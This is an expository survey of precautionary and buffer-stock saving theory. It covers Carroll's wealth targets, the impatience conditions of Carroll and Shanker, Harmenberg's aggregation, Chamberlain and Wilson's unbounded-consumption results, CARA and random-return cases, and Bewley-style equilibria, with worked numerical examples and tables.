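A target of 26 years of income is about sixty times Carroll's 0.44, mainly because the job loss is permanent. At 2 percent interest, a worker who will never earn again loses pay worth 51 years of income, counting the current year, while a worker who loses one year's pay has only that year to cover. Carroll's calibration with β = 0.96, R = 1.04, γ = 3 and growth of 3 percent allows a more direct comparison. With a 5 percent yearly chance of earning nothing for one year, his target is 1.4 years of income, even though his saver also faces other income shocks. With the same chance of losing all income for good, Carroll and Jeanne's formula gives a target of about 22 years.

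Some of this wealth is not strictly precautionary. A higher q makes the worker's future riskier, but it also makes her poorer on average, and she would save for an expected fall in income even if she knew when it was coming. Carroll and Toche separate the two effects by raising the wages of everyone who keeps a job, so that expected income does not depend on q. When q is 5 percent, those wages must rise by an extra 5.3 percent a year. With logarithmic utility, β = 0.96 and R = 1.02, this adjustment cuts the target from 26 years of income to about 8. The faster wage growth makes the worker want to spend some of her future income now. Carroll and Toche point out that if q is large enough, this effect can make the target fall as the risk rises.

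### Why consumption grows as fast as income

With Carroll's main 1992 parameter values, planned consumption would fall by about 3 percent a year if income were certain. But a saver with a wealth target cannot let her consumption grow at a different rate from her income forever. If consumption always grew more slowly, her ratio of wealth to income would rise without bound, and if it always grew faster, she would run out of wealth. *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis* (1997), Carroll's fuller statement of the theory, therefore concludes that average consumption growth equals average growth in labour income, whatever people's tastes are.

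Precautionary saving closes the gap. The approximate Euler equation in Carroll's 1992 article is

expected consumption growth ≈ growth without risk + (γ/2)·(variance of consumption growth)

The variance is large when the saver has little wealth, because a bad draw then forces her to cut spending. Such a saver holds her consumption down now and expects it to grow quickly as her buffer builds up. At the target, the second term is just large enough to raise consumption growth from about −3 percent to 2 percent, the growth rate of income here. A less patient saver would have lower consumption growth without risk, but she also holds less wealth, which raises the variance until consumption and income again grow at the same rate.

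The adjustment is fairly quick. Carroll took a saver at her target and cut her expected income growth from 2 percent to zero. Her consumption fell by 2.85 percent at once, because she now expected a poorer future. It then grew by 0.99, 0.73, 0.53, 0.39 and 0.29 percent in the next five years. Consumption growth averaged 0.01 percent over all six years. He offered this as an explanation for his finding with Lawrence Summers that consumption and income in rich countries grow at nearly the same rate over periods as short as five years.

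The result is a problem for a common method of estimating how willing people are to postpone consumption, which checks whether consumption grows faster where interest rates are higher. Carroll and Toche imagine countries that differ only in their interest rates, all populated by buffer-stock savers close to their targets. Savers in countries with higher rates hold larger buffers, but consumption grows at the same rate in every country. The estimate would therefore be zero, and an economist might wrongly conclude that people ignore interest rates.

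### How she responds to a permanent raise

In his paper on permanent income, Carroll showed that a buffer-stock saver at her target who gets a permanent raise at first increases her spending by less than the full raise, even though she can spend more in every future year. Suppose she has a permanent income of 100 and assets of 60, exactly her target, and then gets an unexpected 10 percent raise. Her target rises with her income to 66, so she saves part of the raise until she has accumulated the extra 6. In Carroll's baseline simulation, the marginal propensity to consume out of a permanent shock averages 0.78, so she would spend about 7.8 of the extra 10 in the first year, and her consumption would catch up with her income later.

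The MPC out of permanent shocks was between 0.75 and 0.92 for most of the parameter values Carroll tried. It hardly depends on patience, and is 0.79 at both β = 0.90 and β = 0.98. A more patient saver has more assets to top up after a raise, but she tops them up more slowly, and the two effects roughly cancel. The yearly chance of zero income has a clearer effect. Raising it to 5 percent increases average assets to 1.39 years of income and lowers the MPC to 0.66.

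The same impatient saver would respond far more strongly if her income were certain and she could borrow freely. If she lived forever, she would spend about 4 more for each extra 1 of permanent income, borrowing against future raises. With 40 years left to live, she would still spend 1.6 more.

Carroll also made some progress on Deaton's conjecture that savers with random-walk income eventually use up any assets they start with. He proved that whenever these savers have positive assets, the ratio of their assets to permanent income is expected to fall. He could not show that the ratio reaches zero in a finite time, because a long enough run of bad permanent shocks can always keep it above zero.

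## Which kinds of impatience keep the target finite

Carroll's saver has a target because, once she is rich enough, her consumption rises faster with wealth than the break-even line does. How impatient she must be for this to happen depends on the interest rate, how fast her income grows and how risky that growth is. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Carroll and Shanker work out the exact conditions. Economists had been using "patience" for several different things, so Carroll and Shanker propose using the word only with an adjective.

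### One year in the life of a very rich saver

Most of the conditions come from following a very rich saver through a single year. Suppose her cash on hand is a thousand times her permanent income. Her wage hardly matters to her, and neither does the risk to it, so her consumption changes each year by nearly the same factor as it would without risk,

Þ = (βR)^(1/γ)

which Carroll and Shanker call the absolute patience factor and write with the old letter thorn. To achieve this, she carries forward a fraction Þ/R of her cash and spends the rest. The return then turns what she kept into Þ times what she had.

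Over the same year, her permanent income changes by the factor G·ψ. From here on, G stands for expected growth alone and ψ for the permanent shock, which averages 1. The year therefore multiplies her ratio of wealth to permanent income by roughly

Þ/(G·ψ)

With Þ = 0.999 and G = 1.03, a year without a permanent shock lowers the ratio by 3 percent, almost entirely because her income has grown. If a shock leaves her income 10 percent below trend (ψ = 0.9), the ratio rises by 8 percent, even though she has slightly less money than before. Whether her wealth stays finite relative to her income depends on the average of these changes, which can be taken in several ways.

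### The conditions and their values

Each condition requires some factor to be below 1. Carroll and Shanker's baseline calibration has G = 1.03, R = 1.04, β = 0.96 and γ = 2. Permanent and transitory shocks each have a standard deviation of 10 percent, and the yearly chance of zero income is 0.5 percent.

| Condition | Factor that must be below 1 | Baseline value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute impatience | Þ | 0.999 | Without risk, she would plan for her consumption to fall. |
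| Return impatience | Þ/R | 0.961 | Without risk, she would spend part of any extra wealth now, however long she expected to live. |
| Growth impatience | Þ/G | 0.970 | Without risk, her consumption would grow more slowly than her permanent income. |
| Strong growth impatience | (Þ/G)·E[1/ψ] | 0.980 | When she is very rich, she expects her ratio of wealth to permanent income to fall. |
| Finite value of autarky | β·G^(1−γ)·E[ψ^(1−γ)] | 0.941 | A person who consumed exactly her permanent income every year would have finite expected lifetime utility. |

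Strong growth impatience is harder to satisfy than growth impatience because the average of 1/ψ is above 1 even though ψ averages 1. For example, if ψ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, then 1/ψ is either 1.111 or 0.909, and its average is 1.01. The average of 1/ψ is also 1.01 in the baseline calibration.

Absolute impatience, the condition in Deaton's model, barely holds here, and for Carroll's saver it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a target. If β rises to 0.98, Þ becomes 1.01 and the condition fails. Without risk, her consumption would grow by 1 percent a year, but her income grows by 3 percent and the factor for strong growth impatience is still only 0.990, so she has a target. If β stays at 0.96 but her income doesn't grow, she is still absolutely impatient, but the factor for strong growth impatience rises to 1.009 and a target is no longer guaranteed.

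### What a sensible solution requires

A wealth target can exist only if the saving problem has a sensible solution. Carroll and Shanker solve the problem for a person with a given number of years left and then lengthen her horizon. They call the solution nondegenerate if her spending rule converges to one under which she spends a positive, finite amount at every level of wealth.

Without risk, this can fail in two ways. A saver who lives on her wealth alone and has n more years to live after this one spends the fraction

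1/(1 + x + x² + … + xⁿ), where x = Þ/R

With the baseline value of x, 0.961, the sum approaches 25.5 as n grows, and the fraction settles at 0.039. If x is 1 or more, which return impatience rules out, the sum grows without limit. The longer she expects to live, then, the less she spends today, and if her life is endless she spends nothing.

The opposite failure arises when income grows faster than the interest rate. The present value of the saver's future income is then infinite, and if she can borrow freely, there is no limit to what she would spend today. A saver who faces no risk therefore also needs G to be below R, a condition Carroll and Shanker call finite human wealth.

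One might expect that risk, by adding a precautionary motive, would force us to assume more impatience. Carroll and Shanker show that it allows us to assume less. A saver who may earn nothing next year never borrows, so even infinite future income does not lead her to spend an infinite amount. And return impatience gives way to a much weaker condition,

p^(1/γ)·Þ/R < 1

where p is the chance of zero income. The left-hand side is 0.068 in the baseline. In Carroll and Shanker's illustration, with γ = 2 and a 10 percent chance of zero income, the condition matters only if savings lose more than 90 percent of their value every year. The same number also describes the behaviour of someone with almost no resources. She spends 93 percent of an extra unit and holds back 7 percent in case next year's income is zero.

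This weak form of return impatience and a finite value of autarky together guarantee a sensible solution. Autarky means life without financial markets, in which a person has to consume her permanent income each year. With γ = 2, utility is −1/c, so income growth makes each later year's contribution to lifetime utility smaller in size, and discounting shrinks it further. Permanent shocks make the expected contribution larger in size, because a fall in income hurts her more than an equal rise helps. In the baseline, each year's expected contribution is 0.941 times the previous year's. If this factor were above 1, the contributions would grow and lifetime utility would not be finite.

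Carroll and Shanker also prove that the value of autarky cannot be finite if return impatience and growth impatience both fail. A saver who satisfies their conditions can therefore be patient relative to the interest rate or to her income growth, but not both.

### The condition for a target

A saver can have a sensible spending rule without having a wealth target. Carroll and Shanker prove that she has exactly one target if she also satisfies the strong growth impatience condition.

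The proof uses the two slopes from Carroll's model. A very rich saver's MPC, 1 − Þ/R, must be larger than the slope of the break-even line, 1 − 1/k, which means that k·Þ/R is below 1. Since k, the average of R/(G·ψ), equals (R/G)·E[1/ψ], the R cancels and leaves

(Þ/G)·E[1/ψ] < 1

which is strong growth impatience. The interest rate now matters only through its effect on Þ.

This calculation assumes return impatience, but the theorem also covers savers who lack it. Suppose savings lose 2 percent a year after inflation (R = 0.98), β is 0.99, and the other numbers stay at their baseline values. Then Þ/R is 1.005, and as the saver gets richer, the share of an extra unit that she spends falls towards zero. She still has a target because, even if she spent none of her wealth, her savings would shrink by 2 percent a year while her permanent income grew by 3 percent on average. Once she was very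 rich, she would therefore expect her ratio to fall by about 4 percent a year.

### What larger permanent shocks do

To show how the target can disappear, Carroll and Shanker quadruple the variance of the permanent shocks, which doubles their standard deviation to 20 percent. The average of 1/ψ rises from 1.010 to 1.041, and the factor for strong growth impatience rises from 0.980 to 1.010. The saver still has a sensible spending rule, since the factor for a finite value of autarky is 0.970. But her consumption stays below the break-even amount at every level of wealth, so she always expects her ratio to rise.

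Doubling the risk to her wage raises the slope of the break-even line from about 0.02 to about 0.05. When she is very rich, she still spends 0.039 of each extra unit, because she pays for almost none of her consumption out of her wage and so the added risk gives her almost no reason to save more. Carroll and Shanker therefore reject the explanation that the extra risk has strengthened her precautionary motive until it outweighs her impatience.

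The line is steeper because a fall in a saver's permanent income raises her ratio by more than an equally large increase lowers it. Larger shocks widen this gap, so her ratio rises more on average even if she carries forward the same amount of money. Her expected ratio can therefore grow without limit while her behaviour hardly changes.

The baseline leaves little room for larger shocks. If the shocks are lognormal, as Carroll and Shanker assume by default, strong growth impatience fails once their standard deviation exceeds 17.4 percent. At the roughly 15 percent that Carroll's survey data suggested, the factor is 0.992, and if income also grew by only 2 percent a year, it would be 1.002, just above the limit of 1. For savers as patient as those in the baseline, the existence of an individual target therefore depends on details of income risk that are hard to measure. Carroll's 1992 savers,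 who discounted the future at 10 percent a year, met the condition by a much wider margin.

### Why total wealth can stay finite

Even when individual targets disappear, the population's total wealth can still settle at a finite multiple of its total income. *Aggregating Heterogeneous-Agent Models with Permanent Income Shocks* (Harmenberg, 2021) shows why with an example in which all households start with a permanent income of 1. Permanent income then rises to 1.5 for half of them and falls to 0.5 for the other half. The half whose income rose now earns 75 percent of all permanent income.

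Suppose each household also has wealth of 1, which does not change. The ratio of wealth to income falls to 0.67 in the lucky half and rises to 2 in the unlucky half, so the average ratio rises from 1 to 1.33 even though nobody has saved anything. Total wealth still equals total income, and weighting each household's ratio by its income gives the correct answer of 1: 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.

The same weighting removes the permanent shock from the condition for a finite total. A very rich saver's ratio changes by a factor of Þ/(G·ψ) each year. Weighting by income multiplies this factor by ψ before averaging, so ψ cancels and leaves Þ/G. Growth impatience is therefore enough, however large the permanent shocks are, as long as the saving problem still has a sensible solution.

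Carroll and Shanker prove that growth impatience guarantees an individual saver a "pseudo-target", a level of wealth at which she expects her cash on hand, measured in money, to grow by the same factor G as her permanent income. The pseudo-target almost equals the target with the baseline numbers, but only the pseudo-target exists when the variance is quadrupled. If every saver started at the pseudo-target, total cash on hand would grow by exactly G in the following year. The long-run ratio for the whole economy differs slightly from the pseudo-target because savers end up at different levels of wealth and the consumption function is curved.

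Harmenberg used his weighting to prove Carroll's conjecture that, in the long run, the total consumption of buffer-stock savers grows at the same rate as their total income. He explains that an individual's ratio grows without limit mainly when her permanent income falls many times in a row. By then she earns so little that she contributes less and less to the totals. These results take the interest rate as given, as in a small country that can lend abroad.

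### Four meanings of a finite stock

The claim that precautionary wealth is "finite" can mean at least four things, and the weaker ones do not imply the stronger.

The strongest is that there is a ceiling on what one saver could ever hold. Deaton's saver has one when her income draws are independent and bounded above. Carroll's saver has no ceiling on her ratio, even if she has a target. However rich she is, her ratio rises in any year in which ψ is below about 0.97, which with the baseline numbers happens in two years out of five. A long enough run of such years would take her ratio past any level, although long runs are rare. Her wealth in money has no ceiling either, because a run of good permanent shocks can raise her income, and with it her savings, by any amount.

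A finite target is a weaker property, since it concerns only what she expects. Weaker again is a stationary distribution of ratios, in which individual savers move up and down but the share of savers at each level stays the same. Harmenberg restates a result that Adam Szeidl proved in a 2013 manuscript, which gives the condition for such a distribution:

log(Þ/G) < E[log ψ]

Logarithms matter here because a very rich saver's ratio after many years is the product of many yearly factors, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. If the logarithm of the yearly factor is negative on average, a very high ratio will almost certainly fall eventually. Szeidl also showed that no stationary distribution exists if the inequality is reversed.

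Finally, growth impatience is enough to keep the ratio of total wealth to total income finite. The next table shows each condition as a factor that must be below 1. Only the standard deviation of the permanent shocks, which are again lognormal, varies.

| What stays finite | Condition | Shocks of 10% | Shocks of 20% | Shocks of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single saver's target ratio | Strong growth impatience | 0.980 | 1.010 | 1.033 |
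| The spread of ratios across savers | Szeidl's condition | 0.975 | 0.990 | 1.001 |
| Total wealth relative to total income | Growth impatience | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.970 |

In the middle column, every saver expects her ratio to rise, yet the distribution of ratios is stationary. This is possible only if the average ratio is infinite, since a finite average would have to rise from one year to the next. For a very rich saver, the median change in the ratio is a fall of 1 percent a year, but the expected change is a rise of 1 percent because a few savers' incomes collapse, which makes their ratios extremely high.

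With shocks of 25 percent, the distribution of ratios never settles, but total wealth still grows as fast as total income. Carroll and Shanker simulated such an economy, which satisfies Harmenberg's condition but not Szeidl's, with 4 million savers over 2,000 periods. In the last 1,000 periods, the average ratio of consumption to permanent income was still rising, apparently at a constant rate, though they do not claim to have proved that the rate is constant.

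Carroll and Shanker concentrate on targets because economists can test for them fairly easily. They find it much harder to imagine a test of whether a distribution is stationary.

### A finite ratio does not limit the amount

Each row of the table concerns wealth relative to income. If income grows forever, wealth can also grow forever while the ratio stays finite. For example, if a population has a total annual income of 100 and total assets of 50, and its income grows by 3 percent a year at a constant ratio, then after a century its income is 1,922 and its assets are 961. Its assets grow without limit but always equal half a year's income.

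Growth impatience can hold even for a saver whose consumption would rise forever without risk, as long as it rose more slowly than her income. For total wealth to stay bounded as well, total income must stop growing.

A stable distribution of the ratio of wealth to permanent income does not imply a stable distribution of wealth in money. A saver's permanent income is the product of all the permanent shocks she has received. If savers live forever, their permanent incomes keep drifting apart, and so do their savings. Carroll and Shanker find this awkward because surveys record wealth in money and permanent income is hard to observe. They add that including death in the model can solve the problem.

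### What mortality changes

Suppose each person faces the same chance of dying every year, and newcomers replace the dead. The variance of permanent income then stabilizes if the death rate is high enough relative to the size of the shocks. If each newcomer starts with the average income of the time, the death rate must exceed about 1 percent a year with the baseline shocks and about 4 percent with the quadrupled variance. At lower death rates, some people live long enough to accumulate so many shocks that the variance keeps growing.

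The effect of mortality on total wealth depends on what happens to the savings of the dead. In a 1985 model by Olivier Blanchard, survivors receive them through annuities, in proportion to their own wealth. Let L be the chance of surviving the year. Each saver now gives next year's utility the weight β·L, because she may die first, but her savings return R/L if she survives. The product is still βR, so neither Þ nor the growth impatience condition changes. Return impatience becomes easier to satisfy, because its factor falls from Þ/R to L·Þ/R.

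Carroll and Shanker compare this with the opposite extreme, in which the state takes the whole estate and the revenue disappears from the economy. The condition for a finite ratio of total wealth to total income then loosens to

L·Þ/G < 1

Survivors' wealth can now grow faster than their incomes, as long as deaths remove wealth quickly enough. If Þ/G is 1.01, the wealth of a very rich group of survivors would grow 1 percent a year faster than income. If 2 percent of the group die each year, the factor for the whole group is 0.98 × 1.01, or about 0.99, so total wealth stays finite relative to income.

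This result depends entirely on the assumption that estates vanish at death. Carroll and Shanker chose it for its simplicity, and they cite findings that the great majority of households leave bequests worth less than 2 percent of lifetime earnings. But those households hold little of the wealth that could grow without limit. If rich savers leave their fortunes to heirs who are just as patient, each death transfers the wealth without reducing the total.

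## When precautionary wealth grows without limit

If a saver's income has no upward trend, growth impatience is the same as absolute impatience, which requires βR to be below 1. Chamberlain and Wilson worked out what happens to savers when βR is 1 or more. Their results concern amounts of money, so from here on m, c and a are amounts again, not ratios to permanent income.

### Savers who are not impatient

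Chamberlain and Wilson model a saver who lives forever and discounts the future (β < 1). Her utility is strictly concave, always rises with consumption, and is bounded above and below. Her income can follow almost any random process, with or without a stable average. She can also face any borrowing limit she is sure she can meet, because they convert such a limit into a ban on borrowing by counting extra credit as income.

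If βR is above 1, then with probability 1 her consumption eventually rises above any given level and stays there. This holds even without income risk, as long as she has some income at some time.

If βR is exactly 1, the return just offsets her impatience, and the outcome depends on whether her income is random. If her income is certain, she wants to consume the same amount every year. Suppose R = 1.04 and she earns 100 a year for ten years and 60 a year after that. She then consumes 73 every year, saving in the first decade for the later drop in income. If she instead earns 60 for the first ten years and 100 after that, she can't borrow against the later income, so she consumes exactly what she earns each year. In general, her consumption never falls, and it approaches the highest level that her later income can sustain.

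If her income is random enough, her consumption instead grows without limit, again with probability 1. "Random enough" means that, whatever has happened so far, the present value of her remaining income has at least some fixed chance of falling outside any sufficiently narrow range. Independent yearly draws satisfy this condition, but pay that is uncertain for ten years and fixed afterwards does not.

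Requiring utility to have both a floor and a ceiling is restrictive, because utility functions with constant relative risk aversion lack at least one of them. When γ is above 1, only the floor is missing, and a positive minimum income solves this by keeping consumption away from zero.

### Why her consumption cannot settle down

The proof follows the marginal value of wealth, V′, which is the gain in expected lifetime utility from one more unit of cash on hand. She can always save that unit and have R more to use next year, so

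V′(mₜ) ≥ βR·E[V′(mₜ₊₁)]

When βR = 1, the expected value of V′ next year is never higher than its value today. Mathematicians call a random quantity with this property a supermartingale. Joseph Doob proved that a supermartingale that cannot fall below zero converges to a finite limit with probability 1, much as a falling sequence of numbers with a floor must converge.

When βR is above 1, the same theorem applies to V′ multiplied by (βR)ᵗ. This product converges to a finite number although (βR)ᵗ grows without limit, so V′ must shrink to zero. The consumer could also spend an extra unit of wealth at once, so u′(c) is never larger than V′ and must shrink to zero too. This happens only if her consumption grows without limit.

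When βR = 1, V′ must go to zero. If it converged to a positive number, her consumption would settle near some constant level, say 100. Suppose she earns 90 or 110 each year with equal chance, and R = 1.04. The present value of her future income averages 2,500, with a standard deviation of 35, while consuming 100 a year forever has a present value of 2,500. Her current assets cannot exactly cover the difference, because nobody knows yet what it will be, and any gap compounds at 4 percent a year. She therefore either breaks the borrowing limit, if her income turns out too low, or accumulates assets without limit, if it turns out too high. Chamberlain and Wilson show that in the second case her consumption must also grow without limit, so it cannot stay near 100.

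Chamberlain and Wilson concede that this proof does not offer a "very convincing economic explanation". Risk may make people save more, but that alone does not explain why their consumption grows without limit. For example, with quadratic utility, a finite horizon and a random-walk income, a saver with βR = 1 consumes her income each year, and her consumption has no tendency to rise. Part of the explanation is that quadratic utility stops rising at some level of consumption. If utility always rises with consumption, marginal utility falls but never reaches zero, so it cannot fall in a straight line. It must flatten somewhere, so the saver is prudent over at least some range.

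The growth can be very slow. For example, a saver might have βR = 1, R = 1.04, γ = 3 and independent income draws that average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. If she spreads an unexpected 10 of income over an endless life, she can raise her consumption by only 0.38 a year. Because the risk to her consumption is so small, she saves very little as a precaution. At a consumption of 100, she expects her consumption to rise by about 0.003 a year, and it would take roughly 40,000 years to double. If βR were 1.02, it would double in about a century even without risk. According to Chamberlain and Wilson, a saver with βR = 1 also runs out of assets at least once on almost every path before her wealth grows for good.

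### When impatience is not enough

As Schechtman and Escudero found, absolute impatience may fail to keep wealth finite if utility is exponential, a case that economists also call constant absolute risk aversion:

u(c) = −(1/α)·e^(−αc)

Here α is both the saver's absolute risk aversion and her absolute prudence. Johns Hopkins University's *Consumption with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion (CARA) Utility* gives the solution for a saver whose yearly income shocks are permanent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

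E[cₜ₊₁] − cₜ = (1/α)·log(βR) + ασ²/2

The term with βR reflects impatience and is negative when βR is below 1. The term with σ² reflects precaution. Neither term depends on the consumer's wealth, so if precaution outweighs impatience at one level of wealth, it does so at every level.

Suppose β = 0.96 and R = 1.02, so βR is 0.979. Her income is 100 with no trend, σ is 10 and α is 0.03, which makes her relative risk aversion 3 at a consumption of 100. Impatience lowers her consumption by 0.70 a year and precaution raises it by 1.50, so she expects it to rise by 0.80 a year forever. Her consumption would tend to fall only if σ were below 6.8.

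In the solution, she spends all the interest on her wealth and saves 40 a year out of her wages. Precaution alone would make her save 75, but impatience reduces that by 35. Her wealth therefore grows by about 41 a year, including the interest on the new savings, whether she starts with a thousand or a million.

The next table compares her with a saver who has a constant relative risk aversion of 3. In each row, next year's consumption has a standard deviation of 10. The entries are expected yearly changes in consumption, and those for constant relative risk aversion are approximate.

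| Consumption now | Impatience, constant absolute | Precaution, constant absolute | Impatience, constant relative | Precaution, constant relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.7 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +2.0 |
| 1,000 | −0.7 | +1.5 | −7 | +0.2 |
| 10,000 | −0.7 | +1.5 | −70 | +0.02 |

With constant relative risk aversion, precaution outweighs impatience in the first row but has almost no effect in the last.

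Exponential utility describes rich people poorly. Someone with α = 0.03 would pay 77 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 100, even if she consumed 10,000 a year. Her relative risk aversion is α times her consumption, so it rises from 3 when she consumes 100 a year to 300 when she consumes 10,000.

Schechtman and Escudero's example shows that precautionary wealth can grow without limit even without permanent shocks. Chamberlain and Wilson report that consumption in this example grows without limit with probability 1, although βR is below 1 and the income draws are independent. Stachurski and Toda require relative risk aversion to have an upper bound, which rules out such cases.

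With independent draws, though, the exception is narrow at ordinary levels of risk. If R = 1.05, an income surprise of 10 permanently changes her consumption by less than 0.5, so the precautionary term shrinks to about 0.003. With α = 0.03, her consumption would keep rising only if βR were above 0.9999.

### When returns are random

A rich saver can ignore the risk to her wages, but the risk to the return on her savings grows in proportion to her wealth. Returns differ widely from person to person. *The Income Fluctuation Problem with Capital Income Risk* cites twelve years of Norwegian tax records in which individuals' average returns on net worth have a standard deviation of 8 percent. These differences are persistent, and richer people tend to earn higher returns.

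Chamberlain and Wilson extended their theorem to random returns. If the average of log(βR) is positive, consumption grows without limit. If it is zero and returns vary enough, consumption rises above any given level at some point, even when income is certain.

At lower returns, wealth can have a stationary distribution. *The Income Fluctuation Problem and the Evolution of Wealth* gives a sufficient condition, which takes a simple form if returns are independent from year to year and relative risk aversion is constant. Let

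s = (β·E[R^(1−γ)])^(1/γ)

The saver carries forward at most a share s of her cash on hand. If s and s·E[R] are both below 1, a stationary distribution exists. When R is constant, s·E[R] equals (βR)^(1/γ), so requiring it to be below 1 is the absolute impatience condition.

A stationary distribution does not put a ceiling on wealth. Imagine that each large fortune, after its owner's spending, doubles in one year out of five and halves in the other four. On average, these fortunes shrink by 20 percent a year. Suppose the numbers of owners are at first as follows:

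| Wealth | Owners now | Arriving from half this wealth | Arriving from twice this wealth | Owners next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 400 | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| 4 million | 100 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The calculation assumes that 1,600 owners have 1 million and that the number of owners falls to a quarter each time wealth doubles, so 25 have 8 million. There is no highest level of wealth. Every owner moves to a different level each year, but the number of owners at each level stays the same.

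Economists call this a Pareto tail. The share of people with wealth above X falls as a power of X, and in the example it is proportional to 1/X².

*The Income Fluctuation Problem and the Evolution of Wealth* proves, under mild technical conditions, that if wealth has no upper bound, its upper tail is at least as heavy as some Pareto tail. The proof requires that a very rich saver has some chance of earning a return that more than covers her spending. In many such models, a household that lives forever will eventually exceed any given level of wealth with probability 1. By contrast, Stachurski and Toda's earlier result implies that with constant returns and βR below 1, wealth can have a tail this heavy only if income does.

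### When the very rich save almost everything

A saver with random returns may spend an ever smaller share of her wealth as she gets richer. Ma and Toda (2021), in *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich*, derived the share she spends in the limit. If returns are independent from year to year, it is

1 − (β·E[R^(1−γ)])^(1/γ)

as long as β·E[R^(1−γ)] is below 1. If that number is 1 or more, the share she spends goes to zero. In years when her investments gain value, her saving rate then approaches 100 percent. Ma and Toda define the saving rate as the change in wealth divided by income, where income includes investment gains but leaves out investment losses.

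This cannot happen if γ is 1 or less. If γ is above 1, a bad return raises the marginal utility of the remaining wealth so much that the saver gains more from protection against losses than she gives up through the lower return. This precautionary motive does not fade as she gets richer, because a larger fortune can suffer a larger loss. When β·E[R^(1−γ)] is 1 or more, no plan could give a saver without wages finite expected lifetime utility. Wages make the problem solvable, but they matter less as her wealth grows, and the share of it she consumes shrinks towards zero.

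If returns are constant and βR is below 1, this requires R below 1, as in the earlier example of savings that lose 2 percent a year. Random returns make it possible at positive average returns. Suppose returns are lognormal with a mean of 3 percent and the saver discounts the future at 4 percent, both continuously compounded. The standard deviation of log returns must then be at least the following for the share she consumes to go to zero:

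| Relative risk aversion γ | Smallest standard deviation of log returns |
|---|---|
| 1 | none is large enough |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 15% |

When she spends almost nothing, her wealth is multiplied by nearly R each year. With γ = 4 and a standard deviation of 15 percent, the average of log R is about 0.019, so once she is rich enough, her wealth tends to grow by nearly 2 percent a year without limit. Yet β times the average return is only 0.99, so she looks impatient by that measure alone. Risk can thus remove the limit on her wealth by making her more cautious about returns than the average suggests.

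Ma and Toda calibrated a more detailed version with American stock returns from 1947 to 2018. Entrepreneurs in the model keep 64 percent of their wealth in risky assets, and a 40 percent estate tax adds to the risk each family faces. The share of their wealth that the very rich consume goes to zero when γ is above about 3, which is within the range of 1 to 5 that Carroll considers plausible. The question is still open. Ma and Toda (2026), in *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption*, cite a 2023 argument by Gaillard and colleagues that the necessary conditions are unlikely to hold with realistic numbers.

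### When people value wealth for its own sake

All the savers so far want wealth only for the consumption it can buy. Some people may also enjoy being rich, or take satisfaction in leaving a bequest. Ma and Toda's 2026 paper adds a second utility function for wealth, with marginal utility

b·m^(−δ)

where b measures how much the saver cares about wealth and δ how quickly that concern fades as she gets richer. What she does at high wealth depends on whether δ is smaller than γ, which plays the same role for consumption.

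Suppose γ = 2 and δ = 1, and a very rich saver becomes a hundred times richer. If she also consumed a hundred times as much, her marginal utility of consumption would fall to a ten-thousandth of its old value, but her marginal utility of wealth would fall only to a hundredth, so she would rather consume less and hold more wealth. Both marginal utilities fall to a hundredth if her consumption rises only tenfold. If she used to consume 4 percent of her fortune each year, she now consumes 0.4 percent. In general, consumption at high wealth is proportional to m^(δ/γ).

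The share she consumes therefore goes to zero whenever δ is below γ, even if b is small. With any constant positive return, she eventually spends less than the interest on her wealth, and from then on her wealth grows every year. This can happen even when βR is below 1 and she faces no risk, so the wealth is no longer precautionary.

If δ is above γ, her love of wealth fades faster than her desire to consume, and in the limit she consumes the same share of her wealth as someone without that love of wealth. If δ equals γ, she consumes a smaller but still positive share. Her wealth then keeps growing only if that share is less than the return she earns.

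Economists include wealth in the utility function because standard models predict too little saving by the rich and too much concentration of consumption at the top. In Ma and Toda's calibration, adding wealth to utility lowered the Pareto exponent of wealth from 2.9 to 1.4. A lower exponent means a heavier tail, and 1.4 fits the data much better. The model still understated the share of wealth held by the richest 1 percent.

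### When attitudes to risk change

Ma, Song and Toda (2026), in *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics*, study a saver whose risk aversion, γ, can change from year to year. If she has any chance of being less risk averse next year, the share of wealth she consumes this year goes to zero as she gets richer.

Suppose γ is 3 this year, with a 1 percent chance of falling to 2 next year, and she consumes 1,000. Her marginal utility today is 1,000⁻³, or one billionth. If γ fell to 2 and she still consumed 1,000, it would be one millionth. Weighted by its 1 percent probability, that outcome alone makes an extra unit worth ten times as much next year as it is now, before discounting and interest. If she consumes 10,000 in both years, the ratio is one hundred. This reason to postpone consumption therefore gets stronger as people get richer, while ordinary precaution weakens.

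The units in which the model measures consumption affect how rich she must be before the effect matters, but they do not change the limit. If the unit were a thousand times larger, her consumption would be 1, and her marginal utility would be the same whether γ was 2 or 3.

The effect reverses for a saver who is certain to become more risk averse. As her wealth grows, the share she spends approaches 100 percent, because an extra unit of wealth will be worth far less to her next year. Ma and colleagues also find that the share spent can stay above zero when risk aversion (γ) cannot fall further. A saver whose risk aversion moves up and down may therefore save heavily in some years and spend heavily in others, so her wealth need not grow without limit.

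## How many savers together push down the return to saving

In the models so far, savers take the return R as given, and whether their wealth stays finite depends largely on how R compares with 1/β. In a whole economy, R also depends on how much they save. Someone has to borrow their savings or put them to use, and the more wealth savers want to hold, the lower the return that borrowers and firms will pay.

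Economists study this with models of an economy that has a very large number of savers. Each saver faces her own income risk and cannot insure against it. Good and bad luck cancel out across the population, so total income is steady and R can be the same every year. Each saver is too small to affect R on her own. Economists call these Bewley models, after Truman Bewley, whose savers protected themselves by holding money. In later models, they hold other assets.

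### A two-period example

*Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets* (Ma, Stachurski and Wu, 2026) begins with a two-period economy that has an exact solution. Households save in the first period, and firms use the savings as capital in the second. Each extra unit of capital adds less to output than the one before, so R falls as total saving rises.

Suppose each household has 100 now, utility is logarithmic, β = 0.96, and owners of capital receive 36 percent of output. Production uses up the capital, and productivity is such that R equals 1/β when wages are certain. Now let each household's wage turn out to be half or one and a half times the average, with equal chance:

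| | Saving per household | R | βR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages certain | 25.7 | 1.042 | 1 |
| Wages risky, R and average wage held fixed | 29.2 | 1.042 | 1 |
| Wages risky, R and average wage adjust | 27.8 | 0.990 | 0.951 |

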